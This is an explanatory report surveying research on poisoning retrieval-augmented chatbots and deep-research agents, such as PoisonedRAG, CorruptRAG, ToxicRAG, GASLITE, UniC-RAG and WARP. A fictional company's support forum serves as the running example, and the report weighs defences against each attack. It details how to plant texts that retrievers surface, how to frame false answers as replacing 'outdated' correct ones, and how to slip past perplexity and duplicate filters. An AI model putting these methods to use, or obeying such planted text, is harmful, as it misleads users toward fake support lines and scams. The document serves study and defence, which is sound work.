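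PoisonedRAG tested four fairly simple defences. One was to paraphrase the user's question before searching, so that it no longer matched the copy at the front of the planted text. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The effect was small because embeddings represent meaning, so a reworded question's embedding is still close to the original's. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, paraphrasing made no difference on Natural Questions.

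Zou and colleagues did not paraphrase the texts in the corpus, because rewriting millions of them would take too much computation. Rewriting only the few that the retriever returns takes much less. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a newer attack, found that the strongest form of this defence was to paraphrase both the question and the retrieved passages. This would probably do little for Halden, since a faithful paraphrase of the planted reply would still contain the false support number.

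Another defence filtered texts by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Garbled writing tends to have high perplexity. But a black-box planted text consists of an ordinary question and a fluent passage written by GPT-4, so its perplexity is ordinary, and any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also removed a large share of the honest ones. It is unclear what the researchers measured, because they say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer (a tool that cuts text into tokens) and cannot predict text on its own. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 2, and the filter lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%.

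Removing duplicate texts had no effect. The filter compared hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one character of the text does, so it could only catch exact copies. GPT-4 had written each planted text separately, and no two were identical. A filter that looked for texts making the same claim in different words might have caught them, but it would also have flagged legitimate texts that agree with each other.

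The last defence was to retrieve more passages. With k = 50 and five planted texts, about 90% of the context is genuine, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. This defence reduced the success rate far more than the others, which fits the finding that genuine passages help the model. But most of the extra passages don't answer the question, so adding 45 of them helps less than adding a few that do. Longer contexts also take more compute to process, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

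### What the experiments took for granted

The researchers put the planted texts straight into the corpus. To justify this, they cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but they did not have to get an edit past anyone, a problem the WARP study examines. They also inserted each text as a finished passage. A real indexing program might split a page between the copied question and the false answer, so that the passage with the question ranks well but lacks the false answer, and the passage with the false answer ranks lower. But with texts this short, a forum reply would usually fit into one passage.

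The attacker also knew the target question word for word, but real users rarely type exactly the same thing. Rewording the question in the paraphrasing test lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues also simulated chats in which the system used earlier messages to rewrite the user's last one before searching. They found the attack less effective there, probably because the rewritten query matched the planted text less closely.

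The experiments used questions with short factual answers, which are easy to score, so they don't show how well the attack would work on questions with long or debatable answers. That gives Halden little reassurance, because a support number is also a short factual answer. The experiments are a weaker guide to whether an attacker could get the bot to talk a customer through installing the "repair tool".

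### Reruns on newer models

The main experiment behind the 97% figure can't be repeated exactly because PaLM 2 is no longer available. When Zhang and colleagues reran the black-box attack in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The planted texts were still retrieved about as often as before, so the difference lay in the generation condition.

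Much of that difference came from the model that wrote the planted texts. Zhang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini to write them, and it often failed to produce a convincing false passage within the allowed number of tries. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts instead, success against GPT-4o-mini rose from 62% to 84%. Success ranged from 63% to 85% across the combinations of GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 models that they tried. They estimated that running the attack on Natural Questions cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, which a criminal could easily afford. A defence tested only on the planted texts released in 2024 may look better than it would against texts written by a more capable model.

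Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet markedly harder to mislead than the others, although they describe all ten as substantially vulnerable.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested a version of PoisonedRAG with one planted text instead of five, to compare it with its own attack. It kept k = 5 and used only questions that the system answered correctly when not under attack. The first row below repeats the earlier results for PaLM 2 with one planted text among the five passages.

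| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Zou and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 55% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 46% | 35% |

The newer models do not look much more resistant than PaLM 2. If anything, the comparison favors them, because the PaLM 2 row counts only cases in which the planted text reached the model, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every question after removing those the system already got wrong. The older GPT-4o resisted the attack better than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on all three sets, so resistance has not improved steadily from one generation to the next. Most of the gap between 97% and these figures seems to come from planting one text instead of five. These results don't show how well the five-text attack would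 work against GPT-5.5.

Other recent work suggests that newer models have improved more against some kinds of planted claims than others. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied AI agents that solve security challenges using a knowledge base. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some planted claims that Claude Opus 4 had accepted, but others still misled the newer models. The study attributes the improvement to stronger prior knowledge or reasoning. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested a different poisoning attack, reports success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4.

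### The two conditions on Halden's forum

The two conditions correspond to the third and fourth of Halden's five steps, which had invented probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The 0.5 is close to what the experiments found for a single planted text. The 0.3 is much lower than the laboratory retrieval rates, mainly because Halden's customers word the question in many ways and the attacker has to guess which wording to match.

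A forum makes that guess easier. Thread titles are questions in customers' own words, and a reply that repeats the question before answering it looks normal. If Halden's indexing software attaches the thread title to every reply, the attacker doesn't need to copy the question. Honest replies would get the same boost, so this would mostly hurt the official help page, which has no such title.

Filling the whole context is harder than getting one passage into it. In the red-light example, the attacker needs one reply that scores above 0.78 to take one place, but three that each score above 0.84, the score of the best honest passage, to take all three. They could open three accounts and post three versions of the same advice, but a moderator is much more likely to notice three new accounts recommending the same phone number in one thread than to notice one. The PoisonedRAG experiments leave out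 this risk.

The attacker may not need all three places. The two honest replies that stay in the top-k contain neither the correct fix nor the real support number, so the planted reply faces even less contradiction than a planted text usually did on Natural Questions. The model's own knowledge is unlikely to help much either. Its training data may include who wrote a famous song, but it can't include the cause of a fault that appeared last week. The improvement that *Poisoned Playbooks* found in newer models may therefore do little for Halden in the first days after a bad update, when most customers ask.

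Halden could use the attacker's method by publishing a few short notices within hours of the first complaints, headed with the questions customers are asking, such as why the light turned red after the update. Even before anyone knows the fix, a notice could give the real support number and tell customers not to install repair tools from anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues needed five correct texts per question to cut the attack's success rate to 11%, but Halden might need fewer because it has only three places to fill.

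## Attacks that use one planted text or cover many questions

PoisonedRAG's best results depended on the attacker planting five texts per question and knowing each question word for word, which a forum spammer may not be able to do. With only one planted text among the five passages, success fell to about half. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG are designed to work with a single text, while GASLITE and UniC-RAG are designed to affect many questions with few texts. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 31 study attacks on questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

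### Calling the correct answer outdated

A lone planted text usually has to compete with at least one correct passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that gives the model a reason to disregard that passage. The planted text opens with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then states that the correct answer is outdated and that the false answer is the latest finding. If this works, the model will treat every correct passage as outdated.

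The attacker needs to know the question and its correct answer, which they can get by asking the chatbot, but doesn't need to know anything about the retriever or the model. One version of the attack fills in a fixed template, and the resulting text reads stiffly. In the other version, a language model rewrites the template into a fluent passage of about 30 words that is also meant to work on related questions.

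The CorruptRAG experiments used 100 questions from each of the three datasets in the PoisonedRAG experiments, with one planted text and five texts retrieved (k = 5) per question. Across four models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded 84–98% of the time, compared with 52–83% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one planted text.

Adding correct texts to the corpus cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. CorruptRAG's success also stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. Both results make sense if the model treats the other passages as out of date.

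All of this took place on frozen copies of public datasets, and the researchers put the texts in themselves.

### ToxicRAG: a story about why the answer changed

CorruptRAG's planted text includes a claim that the answer has changed, but no explanation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) add one in *ToxicRAG*. In their planted text, they acknowledge the accepted answer, invent events that overturned it, and claim that several authorities now agree on the false one. Their example question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. According to the planted text, older cast lists credited Greg Wise, but newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error, and several film archives now name Hugh Grant.

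A language model writes the passage, which is up to 220 words long by default. The attacker then gives the passage and the question to their own model. If that model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker has the passage revised, up to twice. As with CorruptRAG, the attacker needs to know the question but doesn't need access to the chatbot's model or retriever. The finished passage reads like an ordinary paragraph, though its tone is rather official.

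Lu and colleagues tested four small open models: two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives each attack's range of success rates across the four models, with one planted text per question. AuthChain is an earlier attack that cites a chain of invented evidence and an authority.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
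| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG came first or tied for first with every model, but its lead over the next-best attack is small enough to doubt. Each figure comes from one run on 100 questions, and the questions may have differed between attacks. In a later comparison of retrievers, the researchers reran ToxicRAG on Natural Questions with what should have been the same model, retriever and settings. It succeeded 71% of the time instead of 88%, a larger difference than any of its leads.

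The corpora were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115–127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so planted texts made up nearly half the corpus and the experiment barely tested retrieval. MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, is more informative. There, the retriever returned a planted text for 66% of the questions under ToxicRAG and 88% under PoisonedRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded far more often. The 66% counts any planted text, including those written for other questions. Once a ToxicRAG text reached the model, the attack seems to have succeeded about nine times in ten. The style of the passage therefore matters a great deal, even if the ranking of the best attacks is uncertain.

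### GASLITE: aiming at the middle of a topic

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question can still guess its topic. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) describes an attack based on this idea. The attacker collects sample questions on a topic and writes a text whose embedding is close to all of theirs.

In this example, each embedding has only two numbers and is drawn as an arrow of length 1, so its direction describes it completely. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Four of Halden's customers ask about the same fault in different words, and a planted text needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with a question to enter the top-k for that question. The arrows' directions are invented.

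| Customer's question | Direction | Score of a text at 10° | Score of a text at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my router's light red? | 10° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Red light since the update | 30° | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Router broken after the update | 50° | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| No internet since last night | 70° | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The text at 10° copies the first question, so it gets a perfect score on that question but reaches only two of the four customers. The text at 40° reaches all four, even though it matches no question exactly.

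The best place to aim follows from a property of the dot product, which here equals cosine similarity. For a sample of questions $Q$ and a planted text $T$,

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(T)=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)\cdot E(T)$$

The left side is the text's average score over the sample. The right side is its score against a single point, the average of the question embeddings. The attacker only needs to get the text's embedding close to that point, however many questions they have collected. In the example, the point lies at 40°.

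Aiming at the average works badly when the questions have little in common. If the attacker adds a warranty question at 160°, the average moves to about 55°. A text there scores 0.71 on the first red-light question and below zero on the warranty question, so the attacker loses the customer who asks the first without gaining the one who asks the second. An attacker with several texts does better by grouping similar questions and aiming one text at each group, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did.

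The attack was tested on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO with nine encoders. For each of eight topics, such as Harry Potter, half of the real search questions were used to build the planted texts and the other half to test them. With ten planted texts, about one per 880,000 passages, at least one reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine encoders. When the attacker knew the question, a single text ranked first every time. When the questions could be about anything, even 100 planted texts reached the top ten for only 5–20% of the questions on most encoders.

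These figures measure retrieval rather than answers, and a bot with k = 3 would retrieve fewer of the texts. The attacker also needs a copy of the retriever's encoder. Each text begins with the attacker's message in normal prose, but the part that moves the embedding is an odd-looking string of loosely related words. Versions tuned to be more fluent kept most of their success against a filter for garbled text, though text that passes such a filter may still look odd to a moderator.

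Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested GASLITE on real software. They installed OpenWebUI, a popular chat program, on their own machine, loaded the seven Harry Potter books, and inserted the ten texts from the earlier experiment unchanged. The program split everything into passages by its own rules. It retrieved a planted text for 65% of 20 new questions about Harry, and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. Without the added words, the same message reached the model for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The test used a private installation rather than a public service, and the researchers placed the texts themselves.

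Vulnerability differed widely between encoders. Those that place all their embeddings in a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated texts look similar, tended to be easier to attack. Dot product was generally more vulnerable than cosine similarity, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Contriever was the most vulnerable encoder, with one planted text per topic reaching the top ten for every unseen question. Contriever is also the default retriever in the CorruptRAG and UniC-RAG experiments, so their retrieval rates probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against a typical system.

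### UniC-RAG: a hundred texts for hundreds of questions

*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to attack hundreds of unrelated questions at once. It sorts the questions into groups and aims one text at the middle of each group. Ordinary grouping methods make some groups much larger than others, and one text is less effective against a large group. For two groups that together held 54 questions, only 52% of the attacks succeeded. *UniC-RAG* therefore keeps the groups about equal in size, so with 100 texts for 500 questions, each text targets about five.

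Unrelated questions have different answers, so a shared text can't contain a false answer to each. In UniC-RAG's main experiments, the shared text instead contains an injected command telling the model to send the user to the attacker's website, whatever the question. The attack therefore depends on the model following instructions in retrieved text, while the other three attacks can work through false statements alone.

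The table gives results for 500 questions, with k = 5, 100 planted texts, and Llama 3 8B generating the answers. In the last column, each PoisonedRAG text targets one question, so 400 questions have no text targeting them.

| Corpus | Texts in the corpus | Planted text retrieved | UniC-RAG success | PoisonedRAG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,743,629 | 94% | 82% | 16% |
| HotpotQA | 5,633,951 | 100% | 91% | 69% |
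| MS MARCO | 10,017,621 | 84% | 73% | 16% |
| Wikipedia, 2023 | 47,778,385 | 88% | 68% | 17% |

Grouping questions lets an attacker plant fewer texts, but it doesn't make each text more effective. An attack that planted 500 texts, one per question, each containing the full question, succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions and 93% on Wikipedia. UniC-RAG is meant for attackers who can't plant that many texts.

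UniC-RAG was more effective on most of the corpora when the system retrieved more passages. The planted texts all carry the same command, so each extra passage is another chance to retrieve it. On Natural Questions, the success rate rose from 82% with 5 passages to 87% with 20. Rewording the users' questions lowered the rate from 82% to 76% on Natural Questions and from 73% to 53% on MS MARCO, but made no difference on HotpotQA.

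The attacker needs the retriever's encoder and, in these experiments, the list of target questions. The method does not keep the retrieval half of the text readable, so a forum reply built this way would look strange. All the corpora were frozen copies.

### What the retriever's design changes

Geng and colleagues also ran UniC-RAG on HotpotQA with DPR, a different family of encoders, and the attack's success rate fell from 91% to about 60%. The choice of encoder evidently affects how often the attack works, and operators can use other encoders.

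One defense is to combine embeddings with keyword search, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. *Semantic Chameleon* tested this on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer forum. Its attack works only if the system retrieves two planted texts together. The system retrieved both in 19 of 50 attempts with embeddings alone, and in none with the combined search.

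The protection largely disappeared when the attacker tuned the texts for both kinds of search. The system then retrieved both texts in all 25 attempts, although this test used a smaller sample of 2,000 documents. *Semantic Chameleon* reports a success rate of 20–44% for these attempts because it also requires the texts to stay out of the results for harmless questions. An attacker on Halden's forum would have little reason to care whether the texts appeared in those results too.

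Copying the question is a much simpler way to get a text retrieved by both keyword and embedding search. According to *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), texts that repeat the question caused most of the damage to keyword search. Searches using BGE-small, a compact public encoder, retrieved such texts every time.

Reranking adds a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and re-sorts the candidates. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which presents another poisoning attack, reranking lowered the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten from 85% to 73%. Combining reranking with keyword search lowered the share to 67%, and the attack still succeeded 42% of the time.

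A reranker can also help the attacker. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks meant to promote a product in product search. About a fifth of the altered product pages dropped out at the retrieval stage, and attacks using strings of optimised words succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end. But the reranker, itself a language model, moved pages with readable injected commands or persuasive text from tenth place to between third and fourth on average.

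*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cutting pages into passages weakens a planted text. With small passages, the piece of a PoisonedRAG document most similar to the question kept only about 32% of the whole document's similarity. An attack designed to survive cutting kept 81%. The PoisonedRAG documents in this test were presumably longer than the original PoisonedRAG texts. Cutting may matter more for ToxicRAG, whose 220-word texts could easily be split in two.

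There is less evidence on newer language models. The CorruptRAG experiments stopped at the GPT-4o generation, and the ToxicRAG experiments used only small models. *Semantic Chameleon*'s attack succeeded in 8 of 15 scenarios against GPT-4o, 7 against GPT-5.3 and 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results are too close to show a trend. But only one of Claude's 15 answers counted as a safety violation, compared with 13 of GPT-4o's. Newer encoders don't look much safer either. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Qwen3-Embedding about as vulnerable as the average of their original nine encoders.

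### Hundreds of wordings for one red light

Halden's customers ask about the same fault in hundreds of ways. GASLITE works best in this situation, and the attacker can collect sample questions from the forum itself. The invented 0.3 for the retrieval step is therefore not a safe upper limit.

Strange wording has a cost, though. Suppose a GASLITE-style reply raises the retrieval chance from 0.3 to 0.5, but its odd string of words halves the chance of getting past the moderators, from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected number of victims is then

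$$10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50$$

The ordinary, polite reply led to 60. On a forum that people read, the attacker may do better by posting several normal replies in different threads, each in the words of a different group of customers.

CorruptRAG's method has no such drawback. After a bad update, honest users constantly tell each other that the old fix no longer works, and they are often right. A planted reply calling the official page outdated would look normal to a moderator and plausible to the bot. If the reply raised the bot's chance of repeating the advice from 0.5 to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the expected number of victims would rise from 60 to 96.

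It also weakens the plan of publishing official notices with the real support number, since the planted reply can label those outdated too. To keep the reply out of the bot's context, Halden would need three genuine passages that outscore it for each common wording. That is a lot of writing, but Halden can see the questions customers actually ask in the bot's logs, while the attacker has to guess them from the forum. Halden could group those questions, as UniC-RAG does, and write notices for the largest groups first.

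## WARP: one edited forum thread and many research reports

GASLITE and UniC-RAG shape the planted text so that it scores well on many questions. An attacker can get a similar effect with ordinary prose by posting it in the right place. If a forum thread comes up whenever people ask about a topic, a reply in that thread may come up too, however they word the question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this idea at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* and called the attack WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning).

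The targets are deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples. The attacker can use the same search engine as the agent and can post on public sites as an ordinary user, but doesn't know the agent's model, its instructions or the user's exact question. The attacker also can't add new pages to the search results, so they post on a page that already appears there.

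### The same threads for different questions

Zhang and colleagues collected 230 questions on subjects where search engines tend to return UGC and a false answer could hurt someone, such as emergency services, account recovery and customer support. GPT-5.1 reworded each one in ten ways. To save money, the researchers ran only 176 of the resulting 4,334 questions. They form 11 clusters, each covering one topic in many wordings, such as how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service or where to have brunch in Detroit.

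They first ran the questions through three open-source agents without attacking them. STORM researches a topic from three perspectives, Co-STORM runs a conversation among several model-driven experts, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. All three used Google results, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. The table counts pages from eight large UGC platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

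| Agent | Addresses retrieved per question | Share that were UGC | Recurring UGC pages | Clusters with a recurring page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 17% | 54 | 10 of 11 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 19% | 163 | 11 of 11 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23% | 40 | 10 of 11 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the UGC pages, depending on the agent.

The attacker wants the page that comes up for as many of a topic's questions as possible. A page's recurrence score is the share of those questions for which the agent retrieves it. For a page $u$ and a cluster of questions $Q$,

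$$\mathrm{rec}(u)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[u\in R(q)\big]$$

where $R(q)$ is now the set of all pages the agent retrieves while researching question $q$. The highest score for a UGC page was 48%, which corresponds to 16 of the 33 questions in the Xfinity cluster. Most recurring pages were probably much less valuable than that, because the table counts a page as recurring if it came up for just two questions in a cluster.

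An outsider can't see the agent's searches, but they can type a few versions of the question into the search engine and note which threads keep appearing. This gives a rough idea of what an agent will find, since agents that share a search engine retrieve many of the same pages. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred in STORM, so an edit to one of these could affect both agents' reports.

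The number of UGC pages an attacker can target depends heavily on the topic. STORM retrieved 48 recurring UGC pages about cancelling Xfinity and 36 about cancelling Amazon Prime, but only one about weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' websites probably fill the results.

The two commercial agents show only the pages they cite, not all the pages they retrieve. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 12.1% were to UGC, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 different questions. Of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations, three (0.4%) were to UGC, and none were to Reddit.

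Other measurements point to the same difference between the two companies. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that only 18 of 4,932 citations from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 went to Reddit. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), ChatGPT's search leans towards encyclopedias and news sites, while Google's AI Overviews often cite Facebook, Quora and Reddit. In *User First Intelligence* (2026), YouTube's median rank among cited sites was 1 on AI Overviews, 7 on Gemini and 151 on ChatGPT. OpenAI's agent therefore looks like a harder target, though a thread could still influence it without being cited.

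### A simulated edit

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so Zhang and colleagues built GeoStorm, a program that sits between the agent and the search engine. GeoStorm adds the planted text to what the search engine returned only when the agent retrieves a target page, and it leaves the live page unchanged.

Each planted text promoted something that doesn't exist, such as a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin or a cancellation service called CancelEase. GPT-4o-mini wrote a promotional paragraph, rewrote it to suit the cluster's questions and, for the main test, cut it to about 13 words. The texts contained advice for the reader and no injected commands.

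In the main test, GeoStorm added those words to the preview that a search engine shows under a page's link, which is usually about 25 words long. All three agents rely on these previews for Reddit because Reddit blocks them from opening its pages. Adding the words directly to the preview favors the attacker, since Google chooses what goes into a preview and might not choose a new reply far down a long thread. A separate test with full threads avoids this problem.

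The rewriting step also gave the attacker some help, because GPT-4o-mini's input included 80% of each cluster's questions, and most of the test questions were among them. How much this helped is unclear, since 13 words can't refer to many questions individually.

### Exposure, citation and mention

Besides exposure, the study measures whether the finished report cited a page with the planted text (citation) and whether it named the invented product or service (mention). An agent can cite an edited thread for something an honest user wrote there, so citation alone doesn't show that the attack worked.

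Zhang and colleagues tried editing either one page, up to three pages, or every retrieved page from one community, such as a subreddit (a forum within Reddit).

| Agent | Pages edited | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Up to three | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | One community | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
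| STORM | One | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Up to three | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| STORM | One community | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Up to three | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | One community | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

No report named the invented product without exposure, so the overall mention rate is the product of two others. For Co-STORM with one edited page,

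$$0.606 \times 0.506 \approx 0.307$$

The study's headline figure of 38–51%, from the last column, is the mention rate for one edited page, counting only runs in which the agent had already retrieved that page. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the edit, which omits the retrieval condition and mistakes mentions for citations. Harold Triedman, one of the study's three researchers, gave a fairer summary when he told Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, that the success rate was 20 to 40%. He put the cost at two cents per run.

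Even the overall rates leave out some of the 176 questions, because the researchers calculated them only over runs to which they had assigned a target page. The percentages for one edited page are consistent with 39 mentions in 127 runs for Co-STORM and 53 in 143 for STORM. The remaining questions presumably had no recurring thread to edit. If so, counting them as failures would lower the mention rate to about 22% for Co-STORM and 30% for STORM. These lower rates are more useful for estimating the risk to an average user, while the higher ones are more relevant to an attacker who picks topics with popular threads.

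### Why the agents differ

Co-STORM adds every search preview to its store of findings without checking the content, so it cited the edited page whenever it retrieved it. The attack's success then depended only on whether the model named the product in the report, which it did about half the time.

STORM searches more, so it was more likely to come across the edited page. But its simulated experts didn't always use what they found, and it cited the page in 73% of the exposed runs.

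OmniThink is the closest of the three to an ordinary RAG system. It splits the retrieved text into passages and gives the model only the three most similar to each section of the report, so planted text must rank among those three to reach the model. Editing a whole community raised OmniThink's exposure from 57% to 86% without raising its mention rate. Many of the additional threads may have been less relevant, so that their passages didn't rank in the top three.

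The topic mattered too. Once exposed, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of its reports and BananaCoin in 30%. Once exposed, STORM named the company in all of its reports and BananaCoin in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown towing service looks natural in a list of local alternatives, while the model is more cautious about an unknown investment. If they are right, the most effective false claims would be unremarkable ones, which moderators are also least likely to question.

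In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said a short text can be particularly convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the question. His colleague Tingwei Zhang added that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same.

### Full threads and very short texts

A commercial agent might be able to read a whole Reddit thread instead of a preview. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues took full threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words of planted text at the end. The end is the worst place for the attacker, because an agent that cuts off long pages may never reach it. The researchers edited up to three pages per question. The table compares the results with those from the three-page preview test.

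| Agent | Exposure, preview | Exposure, full thread | Mention, preview | Mention, full thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 66% | 36% | 41% | 19% |
| STORM | 88% | 76% | 46% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 79% | 62% | 33% | 18% |

The attack's overall success fell by about a third for STORM and by more than half for Co-STORM, with OmniThink in between. The drop looks smaller in the study because it compares mention rates given exposure, and sets three edited threads against one edited preview. On that comparison, Co-STORM is slightly more vulnerable with full threads (53% against 51%). The planted words made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet nearly a fifth or more of the reports repeated the claim. Evidently, surrounding a false claim with a lot of genuine text isn't enough to keep it out of the reports when none of that text contradicts it.

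The researchers also varied the length of the planted text, using only the Xfinity cluster and the previews. Eight words were usually enough for a citation but led to a mention in only 15–43% of exposed runs. With about 21 words, roughly one sentence, the mention rate rose to 100% for Co-STORM and 89% for STORM, and longer texts did no better. OmniThink's rate moved between 25% and 50% without a clear pattern, probably because passage selection limited it.

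These figures are noisy. Co-STORM's mention rate given exposure was 72% in the length test but 41% in the main test, and STORM's was 67% and 44%, although both tests used the same cluster, the same number of edited pages and text of about 13 words. Each figure is based on a couple of dozen exposures at most, so results for single clusters are only a rough guide. The broader finding that one sentence can be enough is better supported, because results in the main test were similar across nine topics.

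### Questions about supplements

A further test used 460 questions about supplements and drugs, adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding what to take, how much, or in what combination. Zhang and colleagues chose compounds with little formal evidence, such as research peptides and drugs that some people take hoping to live longer. The planted text was written as if by a disappointed user who had switched from the compound in question to one that doesn't exist. The nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

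One of Co-STORM's reports shows how a planted text can gain credibility from honest sources. A drug-review site had reported that 19% of users found the real compound less effective. Co-STORM attached the planted claim to that statistic, writing that some of these users had switched to the invented compound and got better results. The attacker had supplied no statistic, and a reader who checked the 19% would find it correct.

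The subject was realistic. In June 2026, Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide companies had been spamming a subreddit for biohackers to influence AI answers. An attacker who gets an agent to recommend an invented name can sell anything under that name.

### The defences that the study tested

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from reading sites where anyone can post. To test how much quality Co-STORM would lose, Zhang and colleagues removed all search results from the eight UGC platforms and ran the 176 questions again without an attack. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' average score, given by a language model for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

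This defence seems to reduce report quality very little, but the researchers give good reasons to doubt that result. The grades mainly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini writes, and it writes equally well from worse sources. A second measure, of how varied the sources were, also fell only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585, but it doesn't fully capture the difference between a product page and a customer's account of owning the product for two years. For a question about local restaurants or a recent fault, that account may be what the user wanted. It would be better to ask people with the relevant problem which report helped them.

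Blocking also protects only against sites on the list. Several of the study's sample reports about Xfinity cite the company's own community forum. That forum isn't on any of the eight platforms, so blocking them wouldn't exclude it, and the 17–23% figure for UGC doesn't count it.

Another option is to have a language model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, but by their own figures, checking only UGC would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, which many operators could afford. Checking every source would add 33–61%. Their stronger objection is that a filter strict enough to catch a short recommendation would also remove posts by honest customers who name a product they like.

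Perplexity filters, which remove text with unusually high perplexity and had already done poorly against PoisonedRAG, would tend to remove the honest posts here and keep the planted ones. The researchers compared 300 previews containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The previews with planted text had lower perplexity, because a language model writes more predictable prose than people do on forums. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The best of three detection methods scored 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it would still discard a lot of honest, well-written posts.

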